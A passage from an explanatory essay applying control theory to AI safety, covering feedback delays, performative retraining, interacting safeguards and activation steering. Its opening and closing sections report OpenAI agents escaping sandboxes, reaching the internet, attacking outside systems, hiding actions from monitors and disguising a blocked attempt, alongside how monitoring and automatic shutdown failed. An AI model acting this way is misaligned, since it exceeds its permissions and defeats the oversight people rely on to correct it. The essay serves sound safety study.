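OpenAI's first response was broad. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that on 20 July the company shut down the service that ran its training environments. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It made chain-of-thought monitoring compulsory whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or in tests.

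The company also now expects staff to respond to the most serious alerts by pausing the activity, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, the test continued because staff were unsure.

A group of agents can do more in thirty minutes than a person can. Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions from 9 to 13 July, an average of roughly 2.4 a minute, or about 70 every half hour. OpenAI therefore wants severe alerts to eventually shut down a run automatically.

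The next escape tested this on 20 September, when an agent training on an information-search task without internet access found a way to send questions to a public chatbot. It was the first such incident OpenAI had reported since announcing its improvements in August, according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. Monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, but Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours. Stan (2026) gives the same figure in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*.

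The August changes had cut detection time from weeks to minutes, and most of the remaining delay came from the actuator. Suppose an automatic shutdown takes one minute and works 95 times in 100, and people need 150 minutes in the other five cases. The average delay is then about 8.5 minutes, and the failed shutdowns account for nearly nine tenths of it. Halving the failure rate would nearly halve the average, while making the automatic shutdown faster would hardly change it. A developer can measure the failure rate by setting off false alarms on purpose.

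### The second pause and its aftermath

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again, and said it would restart only after confirming that it had closed the gap and attacking its own defences further. For these attacks, it used teams of AI agents that tried to escape from their test environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, and in some cases escaped and reached the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as concluding that it found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. Training resumed on 1 October.

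Eleven days is quick for such repairs, and the evidence that they worked comes mostly from OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot earlier in the year and reported further weaknesses on 22 October. Agents could have used one of these weaknesses to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had since repaired all the weaknesses affecting its product safeguards, but that the two reviewers had not verified the repairs.

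Finding out what had already happened took longer than stopping it. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company on 16 November, alleging that it had failed to secure and monitor its tests. According to the complaint, OpenAI had told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents but had made only 27 public. No court has tested these claims. OpenAI's spokesman told CBS News that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

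If the complaint's figures are right, organisations affected by the other incidents may have had to wait for a private notice, and everyone else could learn nothing from them. An organisation won't know to change its passwords until it learns that someone has copied them. For that organisation, the delay that matters lasts until it hears of the incident, which may be long after the developer has fixed the fault.

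### Correcting a fault that has already gone

When measurements arrive late, a faster or stronger response is no longer always better, because the developer may correct the same error twice.

If there is no delay, each round of correction multiplies the miss by 1 − L, where L is the loop gain, so the miss shrinks as long as L is between 0 and 2. When L is between 1 and 2, the correction overshoots, but each overshoot is smaller than the last.

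Now suppose that the shop's assistant starts to approve 100 refunds a week too many. The developer tightens the system prompt every Monday, but the latest figures describe the week before last. The new miss is then

new miss = current miss − L × previous miss.

The table follows the excess refunds week by week. A negative number means that the assistant wrongly refuses that many.

| Week | L = 1.2, no delay | L = 0.5, one week late | L = 1.2, one week late |
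|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | −20 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 4 | 50 | −20 |
| 3 | −0.8 | 0 | −140 |
| 4 | 0.2 | −25 | −116 |
| 5 | 0 | −25 | 52 |
| 6 | 0 | −12.5 | 191 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 129 |
| 8 | 0 | 6 | −101 |

When L is 1.2 and the figures are current, the error is almost gone by the second week. When the figures are late, the same kind of change by the same developer makes the error swing back and forth by growing amounts. In week 2 the assistant is slightly too strict, but the figures still show 100 refunds too many, so the developer tightens the prompt again. With late figures and L at 0.5, the assistant also becomes too strict for a while, but the swings die out.

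The boundary for a one-week delay is exactly 1. At that value the miss runs through 100, 100, 0, −100, −100, 0 and starts again, for ever. For a delay of d rounds, L must stay below

2 sin(90° / (2d + 1)).

| Delay in rounds | Limit on L |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.45 |
| 7 | 0.21 |

With a loop gain of 0.8, the controller in the one-input example would still settle if its measurements came one round late, though slowly and with overshoot. If they came two rounds late, it would diverge.

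In practice, refunds could not swing without limit, since an assistant can't refuse more requests than it receives. The swings would grow until the assistant alternated between being far too lenient and far too strict. Someone would probably notice and stop adjusting it, which the formula doesn't account for.

### How large a step to take

Loop gain (L) depends on both what the developer does and how strongly the system responds, and a language model's response is hard to predict. If a developer aims for an L of 0.5 and there is no delay, the loop still settles when the assistant responds almost four times as strongly to a new instruction as expected. With one round of delay, the response must be less than twice as strong as expected, and with two rounds, less than about 1.24 times. Feedback can work with a poor model of the system, as its supporters say, but the later the measurements arrive,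 the more accurate that model must be.

The simplest remedy is for the shop's developer to wait until the figures describe the current version before changing the prompt again. The delay then no longer causes instability, and a single change can aim to remove the whole miss. Someone who revises the prompt daily using outcome data that arrives seven days late should correct less than a fifth of the measured miss each time. Waiting is usually easier than keeping to such small corrections, but it leaves each mistake in place for longer.

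Another remedy is to keep a record of corrections that have not yet shown up in the figures. If the figures show 100 excess refunds and last week's change is expected to remove 60 of them, the developer should treat the error as 40. Engineers call a controller built on this principle a Smith predictor. It allows larger corrections without waiting for earlier ones to take effect, but it needs a fairly good forecast of what each change does, so the feedback depends partly on prediction.

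When a failure is dangerous, stopping first and adjusting later avoids most of this trade-off. A full pause is the strongest response, but it can't make the system swing back and forth, because a stopped system does nothing until someone restarts it. OpenAI used this order with its long-running model. It made the first version of the new safeguards deliberately conservative, then reduced needless interruptions while watching the results.

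### A target out of reach

A loop can also fail to settle because it cannot reach its target. Many controllers keep increasing their control signal for as long as an error remains. If a heater is too weak for the room, the signal keeps rising after the heater reaches full power, and it stays far too high even after the weather turns warm. Engineers call this windup, and they prevent it by stopping the signal from rising once the heater is at full power.

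OpenAI's description of the July agents fits this pattern, though only by analogy. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. The agents rarely gave up, and as they spent more effort, some turned to riskier methods, including attacks on other companies' systems. Many had found the required answer days earlier but wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had got it.

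The company's remedy resembles the engineers'. It now trains models on tasks where the best-scoring response is to recognise that the task is broken, ask for clarification or stop. This removes a cause of the behaviour, so no monitor has to react in time. The training works only if the model can tell an impossible task from a hard one, and a model that gives up too easily is less useful.

### When the model changes its own data

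The refund example assumes that customers stay the same while the developer adjusts the assistant. But people adapt to a model, and the developer then retrains it on what they do. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues studied this loop in *Performative Prediction* (2020). A prediction is performative if it changes what it predicts. For instance, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely. The bank then trains its next model on the outcome.

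Suppose that users want answers of 100 words plus a times the length they are used to. After each round the developer sets the length to what users now want. In units of 100 words, the rule is

new setting = 1 + a × last setting.

| Round | a = 0.5 | a = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 3.64 |
| 3 | 1.88 | 5.37 |
| 4 | 1.94 | 7.44 |

When a is 0.5, the answers settle at 200 words, because 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, but when a is 1.2, they grow without limit. The developer makes no mistake in either case, since each new version fits its data perfectly, so the outcome depends only on how strongly users react.

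Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version. They consider a developer who repeatedly retrains a model to have the smallest possible average loss, a number that measures how badly it does on the data produced by the previous version. The process settles if

ε < γ / β.

Here ε, the sensitivity of the data, is how far the data can shift when the model's settings change by one unit. γ measures how sharply the loss rises as the settings move away from the best ones, so a high γ means that one model is clearly best for the data. β is an upper limit on how quickly the slope of the loss changes with the settings or the data. Each round then reduces the distance to the final settings to at most εβ/γ of what it was. In the example with answer lengths, if the loss is the squared error, γ equals β and ε is the size of a, so the condition is that a lies between −1 and 1.

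The theorem guarantees that retraining settles when the condition holds. When the condition fails, retraining may still settle, but Perdomo and colleagues constructed cases in which it never does. They also simulated loan applicants who change their details in response to a credit-scoring model. Retraining settled when the applicants reacted weakly, but not when they reacted strongly enough.

### Smaller steps and older data

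Smaller steps help with one kind of failure to settle. Suppose users react against what they get, so that a is −1.2. If answers are now 40 words long and the developer fully meets each new wish, the length goes to 52, then 38, 55 and 34, in ever wider swings. If the developer moves only halfway towards each new wish, the length goes from 40 words to 46, then to about 45, and stays there. With a at +1.2, going halfway only slows the growth, because users want still longer answers after each step and the next step therefore goes in the same direction.

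Kongsilp's small shopping models behaved like this second case when their failures received polite thanks. Smaller nightly updates alone would probably only have delayed their collapse.

OpenAI found a related loop in the training behind the Hugging Face intrusion, before any user was involved. Agents sometimes earned rewards after probing parts of their environment they were not supposed to use. The rewards made probing more common, so later rounds contained more of it to reward. OpenAI reports that the rate of probing rose during one training run and thinks this may have contributed to what the agents did in July. To stop such a loop, developers have to change what earns a reward.

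Mixing in data that the model has not influenced also weakens the loop. Suppose a quarter of the data on answer length comes from people who have never used the assistant and want 100 words. With a at 1.2, and length measured in hundreds of words, the rule becomes 1 + 0.9 × last setting, which settles, but at 1,000 words. If half the data comes from such people, it settles at 250. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) found a comparable effect in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* when they trained language models on text written by earlier models. The error grew with each generation when new text replaced the old, but stayed within limits when they kept the original human text and added to it.

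Repeated correction can settle on a bad result. In the example, answers of 1,000 words are stable, but few readers would want them. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that retraining can stop at a model far from the best one available, because retraining never accounts for how the next version will change the data.

### Where language models break the assumptions

Strong convexity, the property that γ measures, requires a single best setting with a loss that curves upwards in every direction around it. A language model with billions of weights has many settings that work about equally well. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) replaces this assumption with one about the model's outputs, and requires the data to react smoothly to those outputs instead of to the weights. The new assumptions are more realistic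 for neural networks, but they still rule out sudden reactions, such as a crowd of new users who arrive once the model can do a job it couldn't do before.

The original theorem also assumes that the data depend only on the current model, but users' habits, saved memories and text on the web reflect older versions too. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2022) accounts for this history and finds conditions under which retraining still settles. Its result requires that the population would settle if the model stayed the same, which may not hold for a product whose users are still discovering what it can do.

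In practice, developers retrain by taking a limited number of steps on a sample of data, rather than finding the exact minimum on unlimited data. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020), proved that this partial training can also converge, whether the developer releases every small update or collects several first. This is the most reassuring of the later results for a product like Cursor's, but the proof still relies on the same strong assumptions about the loss and the users' reactions.

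So a developer can't use the theorem to prove that retraining a chat assistant will settle. But the theorem does show that the quantity to measure is how strongly users' later behaviour depends on the version they had. A developer can estimate this for one feature by giving 200-word answers to one random group and 300-word answers to another, then asking each group a month later what length it prefers. If the second group wants 50 words more than the first, a is about 0.5. If it wants 120 more, retraining on these preferences will make answers longer and longer.

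## What control theory says when many inputs interact

Retraining an assistant to give longer answers rarely changes only their length. Longer answers may also sound friendlier, contain more errors or trigger a filter more often. When one input affects several outputs, correcting one output disturbs the others, and corrections that work one at a time can fail when run together. Control theory has exact results about this for linear systems, where the effects of separate inputs add up.

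### The gain matrix

Suppose the system prompt of the shop's refund assistant has one setting for detail and one for warmth, and a grader scores the answers for length and friendliness. Raising the detail setting makes the answers longer, and also friendlier, because a full explanation sounds friendlier than a curt one. Answers also get both friendlier and longer when the warmth setting is raised, because it adds greetings and apologies.

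| | Detail up by 1 | Warmth up by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in length | 1 | 0.9 |
| Change in friendliness | 0.9 | 1 |

Engineers call this table a gain matrix. It lists how far each input moves each output. If d is the change in detail and w the change in warmth, then

length = d + 0.9w

friendliness = 0.9d + w.

To make the answers both longer and friendlier by 1, the developer raises each setting by about 0.53. To make them longer by 1 but less friendly by 1, the developer has to raise detail by 10 and lower warmth by 10. The two settings have nearly the same effect, so opposite changes mostly cancel, and length and friendliness each move by only a tenth as much as the settings do.

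Such large inputs also magnify small errors. Suppose the change in detail is 10 per cent too large and the change in warmth 10 per cent too small, making them +11 and −9. Length then rises by 11 − 8.1 = 2.9, and friendliness rises by 9.9 − 9 = 0.9, although the developer wanted it to fall. The same percentage errors hardly matter when both scores are meant to rise, since they then go up by 1.005 and 0.995. With a single input, a forecast helped as long as it was off by less than 100 per cent, but with these two inputs an error of 10 per cent in each can be enough to move an output in the wrong direction.

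### Two loops on one system

Suppose one employee watches length and adjusts only detail, while a colleague watches friendliness and adjusts only warmth. Each corrects the entire error in every round, so either one working alone would finish in one round.

When both work at once, they keep undoing each other's corrections. If the answers start out 1 too long, the employee in charge of length lowers detail by 1, which fixes the length but leaves friendliness 0.9 too low. The colleague then raises warmth by 0.9, which makes the answers 0.81 too long. Each correction leaves an error 90 per cent as large as the one before, so it takes 44 corrections to bring the error below 1 per cent of its original size.

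In another assistant, each setting might move the other score twice as far as its own, so the matrix has the rows (1, 2) and (2, 1). The table shows what happens if each employee corrects half the miss in every round.

| Round | Length miss, length loop alone | Length miss, both loops | Friendliness miss, both loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.25 | −1 |
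| 3 | 0.13 | 1.63 | −1.75 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 2.56 | −2.5 |

Each loop settles when it runs alone, but together they diverge, and the gap between the two misses grows by half in every round. Smaller steps stopped the swings that delay caused, but here they only slow the growth. If each employee corrects a tenth of the miss, the gap still grows by 10 per cent per round, and it would grow at any positive gain.

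The cause is a reversed sign. Raising detail by 1 lengthens the answers by 1 but also raises friendliness by 2. To bring friendliness back, the colleague must lower warmth by 2, which shortens the answers by 4. With the friendliness loop running, raising detail by 1 therefore shortens the answers by 3. Millidge's requirement that an actuator push in the right direction has to hold while all the other loops are running, which testing one loop at a time can't establish.

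### Bristol's test

In 1966 the engineer Edgar Bristol published a way to detect such cases from the gain matrix. For each input-output pair, his method divides the gain when all other loops are off by the gain when those loops hold their outputs on target. The table of these ratios is called the relative gain array.

In the diverging example, the ratio for detail and length is 1/(−3), or about −0.33. A negative value means that a loop that works alone will push the wrong way once the other loops are running. A value near 1 means the other loops make little difference.

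| Gain matrix | Detail corrects length, warmth corrects friendliness | Detail corrects friendliness, warmth corrects length |
|---|---|---|
| Rows (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1) | 5.26 | −4.26 |
| Rows (1, 2) and (2, 1) | −0.33 | 1.33 |

The employees can easily fix the diverging system by swapping settings. If each then corrects half the miss, at most 75 per cent of it remains after each round.

Swapping would make the other system worse. Its large value of 5.26 instead shows how little error the matrix can tolerate. If detail really moves length by 0.81 instead of 1, an error of 19 per cent (1/5.26), both settings change the scores in exactly the same proportion, so no combination of them can make the answers longer and less friendly. If the true gain is lower still, the two loops diverge.

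A developer who knows the matrix can do better than separate loops by calculating both settings together from both measurements, which engineers call multivariable design. The earlier attempt raised length by 2.9 and friendliness by 0.9, when the targets were +1 and −1. Both scores are now 1.9 too high, so the developer lowers both settings by 1. Even if one change is again 10 per cent too large and the other 10 per cent too small, the scores end up at +0.99 and −0.99. This takes two rounds, compared with 44 for the separate loops, but users experience a large miss after the first round.

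The array uses only the effects that remain once the system has settled, so it doesn't show the effects of delays. Computing it also requires knowing every gain, and the number of gains rises from four with two inputs and two outputs to 400 with twenty of each.

### Requisite variety

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), stated a limit on control that doesn't depend on numerical outputs. His law of requisite variety compares the number of different disturbances with the number of different responses available.

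Suppose that customers send 1,000 kinds of request and an assistant has ten standard replies. Suppose also that any given reply leads to a different outcome for each kind of request. Each reply can then bring only one kind of request to a particular outcome, so all ten together can bring at most ten kinds there. The 1,000 kinds must lead to at least 100 different outcomes. In general, under this assumption,

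number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances / number of responses.

The law sets a minimum number of responses, but having enough doesn't guarantee good control. An assistant with 1,000 replies can still choose the wrong ones. The law's assumption fails when one response works against many disturbances. A thermostat needs only "on" and "off" to deal with open windows, frost and a crowd of guests. Similarly, when a filter blocks an answer, the user gets no answer, whatever the request was.

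So the law leaves open whether a controller has to be as complicated as the system it controls, and whether people can control an AI more capable than they are. Switching a system off is a single response that works against every kind of misbehaviour, but only as long as the system can't prevent it.

### Many inputs on one assistant

An assistant in use has more than two inputs. Its system prompt, memory, tools, training rewards and filters all affect the same answers, and different teams may adjust them. Suppose the assistant promises too many refunds, and one team sets the filter to block more of these promises. Customers whose answers are blocked give poor ratings. Another team trains the assistant on these ratings, which makes it more agreeable. It then promises more refunds and the filter blocks more answers, even though both teams responded sensibly to what they measured.

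This cycle dies out if each round produces fewer extra promises than the one before. If 100 extra promises lead, through blocked answers and poor ratings, to 60 new ones, and later rounds shrink in the same proportion, the total approaches 250. If they lead to 120, the cycle grows until someone intervenes.

Testing changes one at a time can miss interactions between them. If a developer can switch each of five changes on or off, there are 32 combinations. In a linear system, the developer can predict all of them from six tests, one with no changes and one with each change alone. If the effects aren't additive, those six tests don't determine the results of the other 26 combinations. Even in a linear system, the prediction covers only the outputs that someone measured. OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o had each looked harmless alone, but none of the tests it required before release measured sycophancy.

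### Perrier's Alignment Control Stack

*Out of Control* (Perrier, 2025), a position paper without experiments, argues that alignment research lacks both the formal methods of control theory and a shared map of where each safeguard acts and how safeguards affect one another. It proposes a ten-layer map called the Alignment Control Stack.

| Layer | Something to measure | Something to change |
|---|---|---|
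| 1. Physical infrastructure | Temperature and power use | Chip voltage and speed |
| 2. System software | Blocked operations | Limits on files and network access |
| 3. AI framework | Size of weight updates | A cap on that size |
| 4. Model architecture | Number of weights | Number and type of layers in the network |
| 5. Training process | Error on test data | Training data and objective |
| 6. Behavioural output | Accuracy, toxicity | Filters, referral to a person |
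| 7. Interpretability and explanation | Whether explanations predict behaviour | The model's internal state |
| 8. Preference and reward | People's preferences between answers | Reward models, written principles |
| 9. Multi-agent and social | How often agents cooperate | Incentives, rules for communication |
| 10. Societal impact | Incidents, lost jobs | Laws and audits |

Actions at a low layer affect the layers above, and problems that appear high up often need a correction lower down. Poor training data at layer 5, for example, can defeat a good filter at layer 6. Perrier wants each layer to have its own controller, with a guarantee about its behaviour that the layer above can rely on, such as a limit on how strongly an input can affect an output.

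The paper works this out only for a toy model of layers 5 and 6:

new weights = weights − update + noise

score = c · weights + noise.

The score measures one behaviour, such as toxicity, and c lists how strongly each weight affects it. The aim is to keep the score near a target while keeping the weights and the updates small. Control theory has a complete solution to this kind of problem. An estimator called a Kalman filter compares each score with the one it predicted and shifts its estimate of the weights by a fixed share of the difference. The controller then makes an update proportional to the estimate. By a theorem called the separation principle, an engineer can design the estimator and the controller independently and still get the best expected trade-off between these aims.

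The guarantee depends on strong assumptions: the score is a weighted sum of the weights, c is known and constant, the noise follows a bell curve, and the penalty grows with the square of each miss. A squared penalty penalizes a toxicity score below the target as much as one equally far above it.

More seriously, the toy model assumes that developers know how the weights determine behaviour but have to estimate the weights, when the reverse is true.

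The single score can also hide changes in other behaviours. Suppose a model has two weights, with toxicity equal to their sum and accuracy to their difference. If the weights drift from 5 and 5 to 8 and 2, toxicity stays at 10 while accuracy goes from 0 to 6. No series of toxicity scores would reveal the change, because each score depends only on the sum. A loop can therefore hold toxicity exactly on target while accuracy drifts. If random noise affects both weights independently, uncertainty about their difference grows without limit, and the equation for the filter's steady setting has no solution.

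Perrier argues that language models are not too large and irregular for such methods, because control theory has tools for uncertain systems and approximate models can still give useful safety limits. Those tools usually require a known limit on the approximate model's error, and nobody has established one for a language model's behaviour. For several AI systems that influence one another, Perrier proposes game theory, which looks for a set of strategies in which no system could do better by changing only its own. The equations are very hard to solve at scale, and Perrier concedes that computing the answers may remain difficult. With six variables that can each take ten values, a direct calculation already covers a million states.

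A developer who changes a reward can use the stack as a checklist, going through the layers and asking what else the change will affect, but someone still has to measure the gains.

### What a prompt can make a model say

Engineers ask which outputs a system's inputs can produce before they ask how to steer it. They call an output reachable from a given starting point if some input leads to it from there, and they call a system controllable if the outputs of interest are reachable from every starting point.

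Researchers have applied these definitions to language models in different ways. *Taming AI Bots* (2023) calls a model controllable if some prompt leads it almost certainly to any given meaningful sentence. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, also allowed meaningless text and proved a limit for self-attention, the part of a language model in which tokens exchange information. Part of a layer's output comes from the text already there. If this part points too far away from the desired output, a short prompt can't make up for it. The output is unreachable if

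misdirected part > k × γ,

where k is the number of tokens in the prompt and γ limits how much each can contribute. If the misdirected part has size 4 and γ is 0.5, no prompt of seven tokens or fewer can succeed. Eight or more might, but the theorem doesn't promise it. It also covers a single self-attention layer and not a whole model, which has many layers with other operations between them.

In experiments with passages from Wikipedia, the researchers searched for prompts of up to ten tokens that would make a chosen token the model's most likely next one. They used Falcon and Llama models with 7 to 40 billion weights. They found such a prompt at least 97 per cent of the time when the target was the token that really came next, and at least 85 per cent of the time when it was one of the model's 75 most likely tokens. When they chose targets evenly from the most to the least likely, the rate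 for the smaller Falcon model was 46 per cent. But some of the least likely tokens became the most likely with four prompt tokens or fewer.

These rates are minimums, because a failed search doesn't prove that no prompt exists. They cover only one token from models that are now old, and getting a model to produce one chosen word is much easier than controlling a whole conversation. The result is more worrying for a developer who wants to prevent an output, since users may be able to elicit it even if it is improbable in ordinary use.

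### Reaching a target and staying on it

In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) studied a property closer to what users want. They asked three small models for a story with a given formality, on a scale from 0 to 1, and scored the result with a separate program. If the score was off, they told the model in the next message whether the story was too formal or too informal, and gave the requested and measured scores. Each conversation had five turns.

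Without examples in the request, none of the models could reach the whole range. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could reach every level by the fifth turn from at least 90 per cent of the opening messages, but SmolLM3-3B could not. Giving examples in advance helped Qwen and Gemma more than four rounds of correction did, while correction helped SmolLM3 more, so the experiment doesn't show that either approach is better in general.

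Even with this unusually exact feedback, the models often overshot the requested level. Larger Qwen models could reach more of the range, but one with 14 billion weights still missed the requested level by about 0.25 on average, compared with about 0.33 for random stories. Models did better on simpler tasks, and Gemma3-4B was almost perfect at producing even or odd numbers on request. When asked for images with up to 20 objects, the best image model was typically off by 3.5 objects.

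Cheng and colleagues also proved how many samples such a test needs, without assuming anything about how the model works. With ten levels, 104 samples from one starting point are enough to find, with 95 per cent confidence, every level that occurs at least 5 per cent of the time. The guarantee covers only the kinds of prompt, the scoring program and the opening messages that the tester chose. The test also needs many more samples when several outputs matter. Six outputs with ten levels each have a million combinations, and the theorem requires at least as many samples as combinations. Fewer combinations may occur in practice because outputs tend to vary together, and a tester can reduce the number to two by recording only "safe" or "unsafe".

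### Steering a model from the inside

Researchers have measured interaction most directly in activation steering, which changes a model's internal state while it produces text. For example, they take the model's average state over friendly sentences, subtract its average over unfriendly ones, and add the resulting list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the state. Nosrati and colleagues class this as feedback because it acts on the state, but the basic method is feedforward because it adds the same vector without measuring what the model does.

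Two steering vectors can reproduce the first gain matrix exactly. Suppose a trait strengthens in proportion to how far the state moves in the direction of its vector. If the vectors for detail and warmth have length 1 and are 26 degrees apart, adding either one moves the state 0.9 units in the other's direction for every unit in its own.

The usual remedy is to make the vectors orthogonal (at right angles). The researcher removes the part of the warmth vector that points in the direction of detail, so that adding warmth no longer lengthens the answers. But little of the vector is left, and the researcher has to apply it 2.3 times as strongly for the same gain in friendliness. The detail vector still makes the answers friendlier unless the researcher changes it too.

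Experiments with several vectors disagree about how well they combine. *ORBIT* (2026) cites an early systematic study that found simple addition "largely unsuccessful". *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) reports that traits weakened by at least 15 per cent when researchers applied two vectors at once, and that one trait often dominated. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026), setting one trait could partly undo an earlier one, and orthogonal vectors solved the problem. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) found that addition works reliably for language, conciseness and willingness to answer forbidden requests if each vector acts at the right layer and strength, and that it works better the closer the vectors are to orthogonal. Interaction therefore seems manageable for a few carefully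 tuned traits. There is room for many more, since *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention* (2025) points out that a model with a 4,096-dimensional state can hold far more orthogonal vectors than anyone needs.

Traits that nobody meant to steer are a bigger problem. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) describes the closest thing to a measured gain matrix for language models. The researchers steered each of 67 behaviours in three models and recorded the effect on all the others, giving 4,422 possible side effects per model. Side effects were widespread and often asymmetric. For example, steering one behaviour might strengthen a second, even though steering the second weakened the first.

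Overlap alone cannot explain this asymmetry, because the overlap between two directions is the same whichever one starts from, and so would give both side effects the same sign. Orthogonal vectors alone are therefore unlikely to remove all the side effects. For feedback, opposite signs are less dangerous than they sound. If the matrix has the rows (1, 2) and (−2, 1), two separate loops settle provided that each corrects less than 40 per cent of its miss per round. Side effects of the same sign, when strong enough, prevent the loops from settling at any step size.

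Steering also lowers output quality. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steered models scored 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 88 for prompted models, and often lost track of the user's question. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) compared several steering methods with prompting on two models. Stronger steering generally increased both the intended effect and the side effects, and no method produced more of the intended effect than prompting without greater side effects overall. The extra steering that orthogonal vectors require may therefore add side effects.

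### Which results carry over to AI

The two diverging loops are a counterexample to the general claim that corrections which settle when tested alone will also settle together. Since that claim fails even for a system with four known numbers, a developer can't assume it holds for a language model.

The arithmetic of the gain matrix also holds for averages over many conversations, as long as the effects of separate changes add together, which a developer can test. Suppose 5 per cent of customers write again about the same refund, and either a new prompt or a new filter alone lowers this to 4 per cent. If the effects add, both together should lower it to 3 per cent. A developer who tries all four versions (neither change, each alone, and both) on 2,000 customers each can estimate the departure from this sum to within about 2 percentage points. If 7 per cent write again with both changes, the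 effects don't add, and the developer shouldn't use the matrix to predict other combinations.

For larger changes, the relative gain array and multivariable design serve only as warnings about what to look for, because both rely on the roughly linear response near the target that Millidge also assumed. But the smallest possible change to a prompt is one token, and Bhargava and colleagues found that a few tokens can turn one of the least likely outputs into the most likely.

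Gains also change with context. *SteeringSafety* (2025) found that side effects depended on the combination of steering method, model and behaviour. Steering models to invent fewer facts shifted political views in opposite directions in different models. A matrix measured on one version may therefore have the wrong signs for the next. In the first example, a 19 per cent error in a single gain made the task impossible. A developer who relies on such measurements has to repeat them after every update, in both short and long conversations.

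Many of the outputs people care about aren't numbers. Nobody can subtract the advice an assistant gave from the advice it should have given and correct 40 per cent of the difference. A grader can score the advice, but the matrix then describes the score, not the advice. Requisite variety still applies because it only requires counting different outcomes, although someone has to decide which differences matter.

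The results are least reliable when a system takes its controller into account. A heated room doesn't adapt to its thermostat, but OpenAI's long-running model disguised its attempt after a scanner had blocked it, so the safeguard changed the behaviour it was supposed to detect. Engineers' guarantees against an opponent, such as those for Shah's pushed vehicle, require a known limit on what the opponent can do and measurements that it can't tamper with. A model that finds its way round a scanner may not meet either condition.
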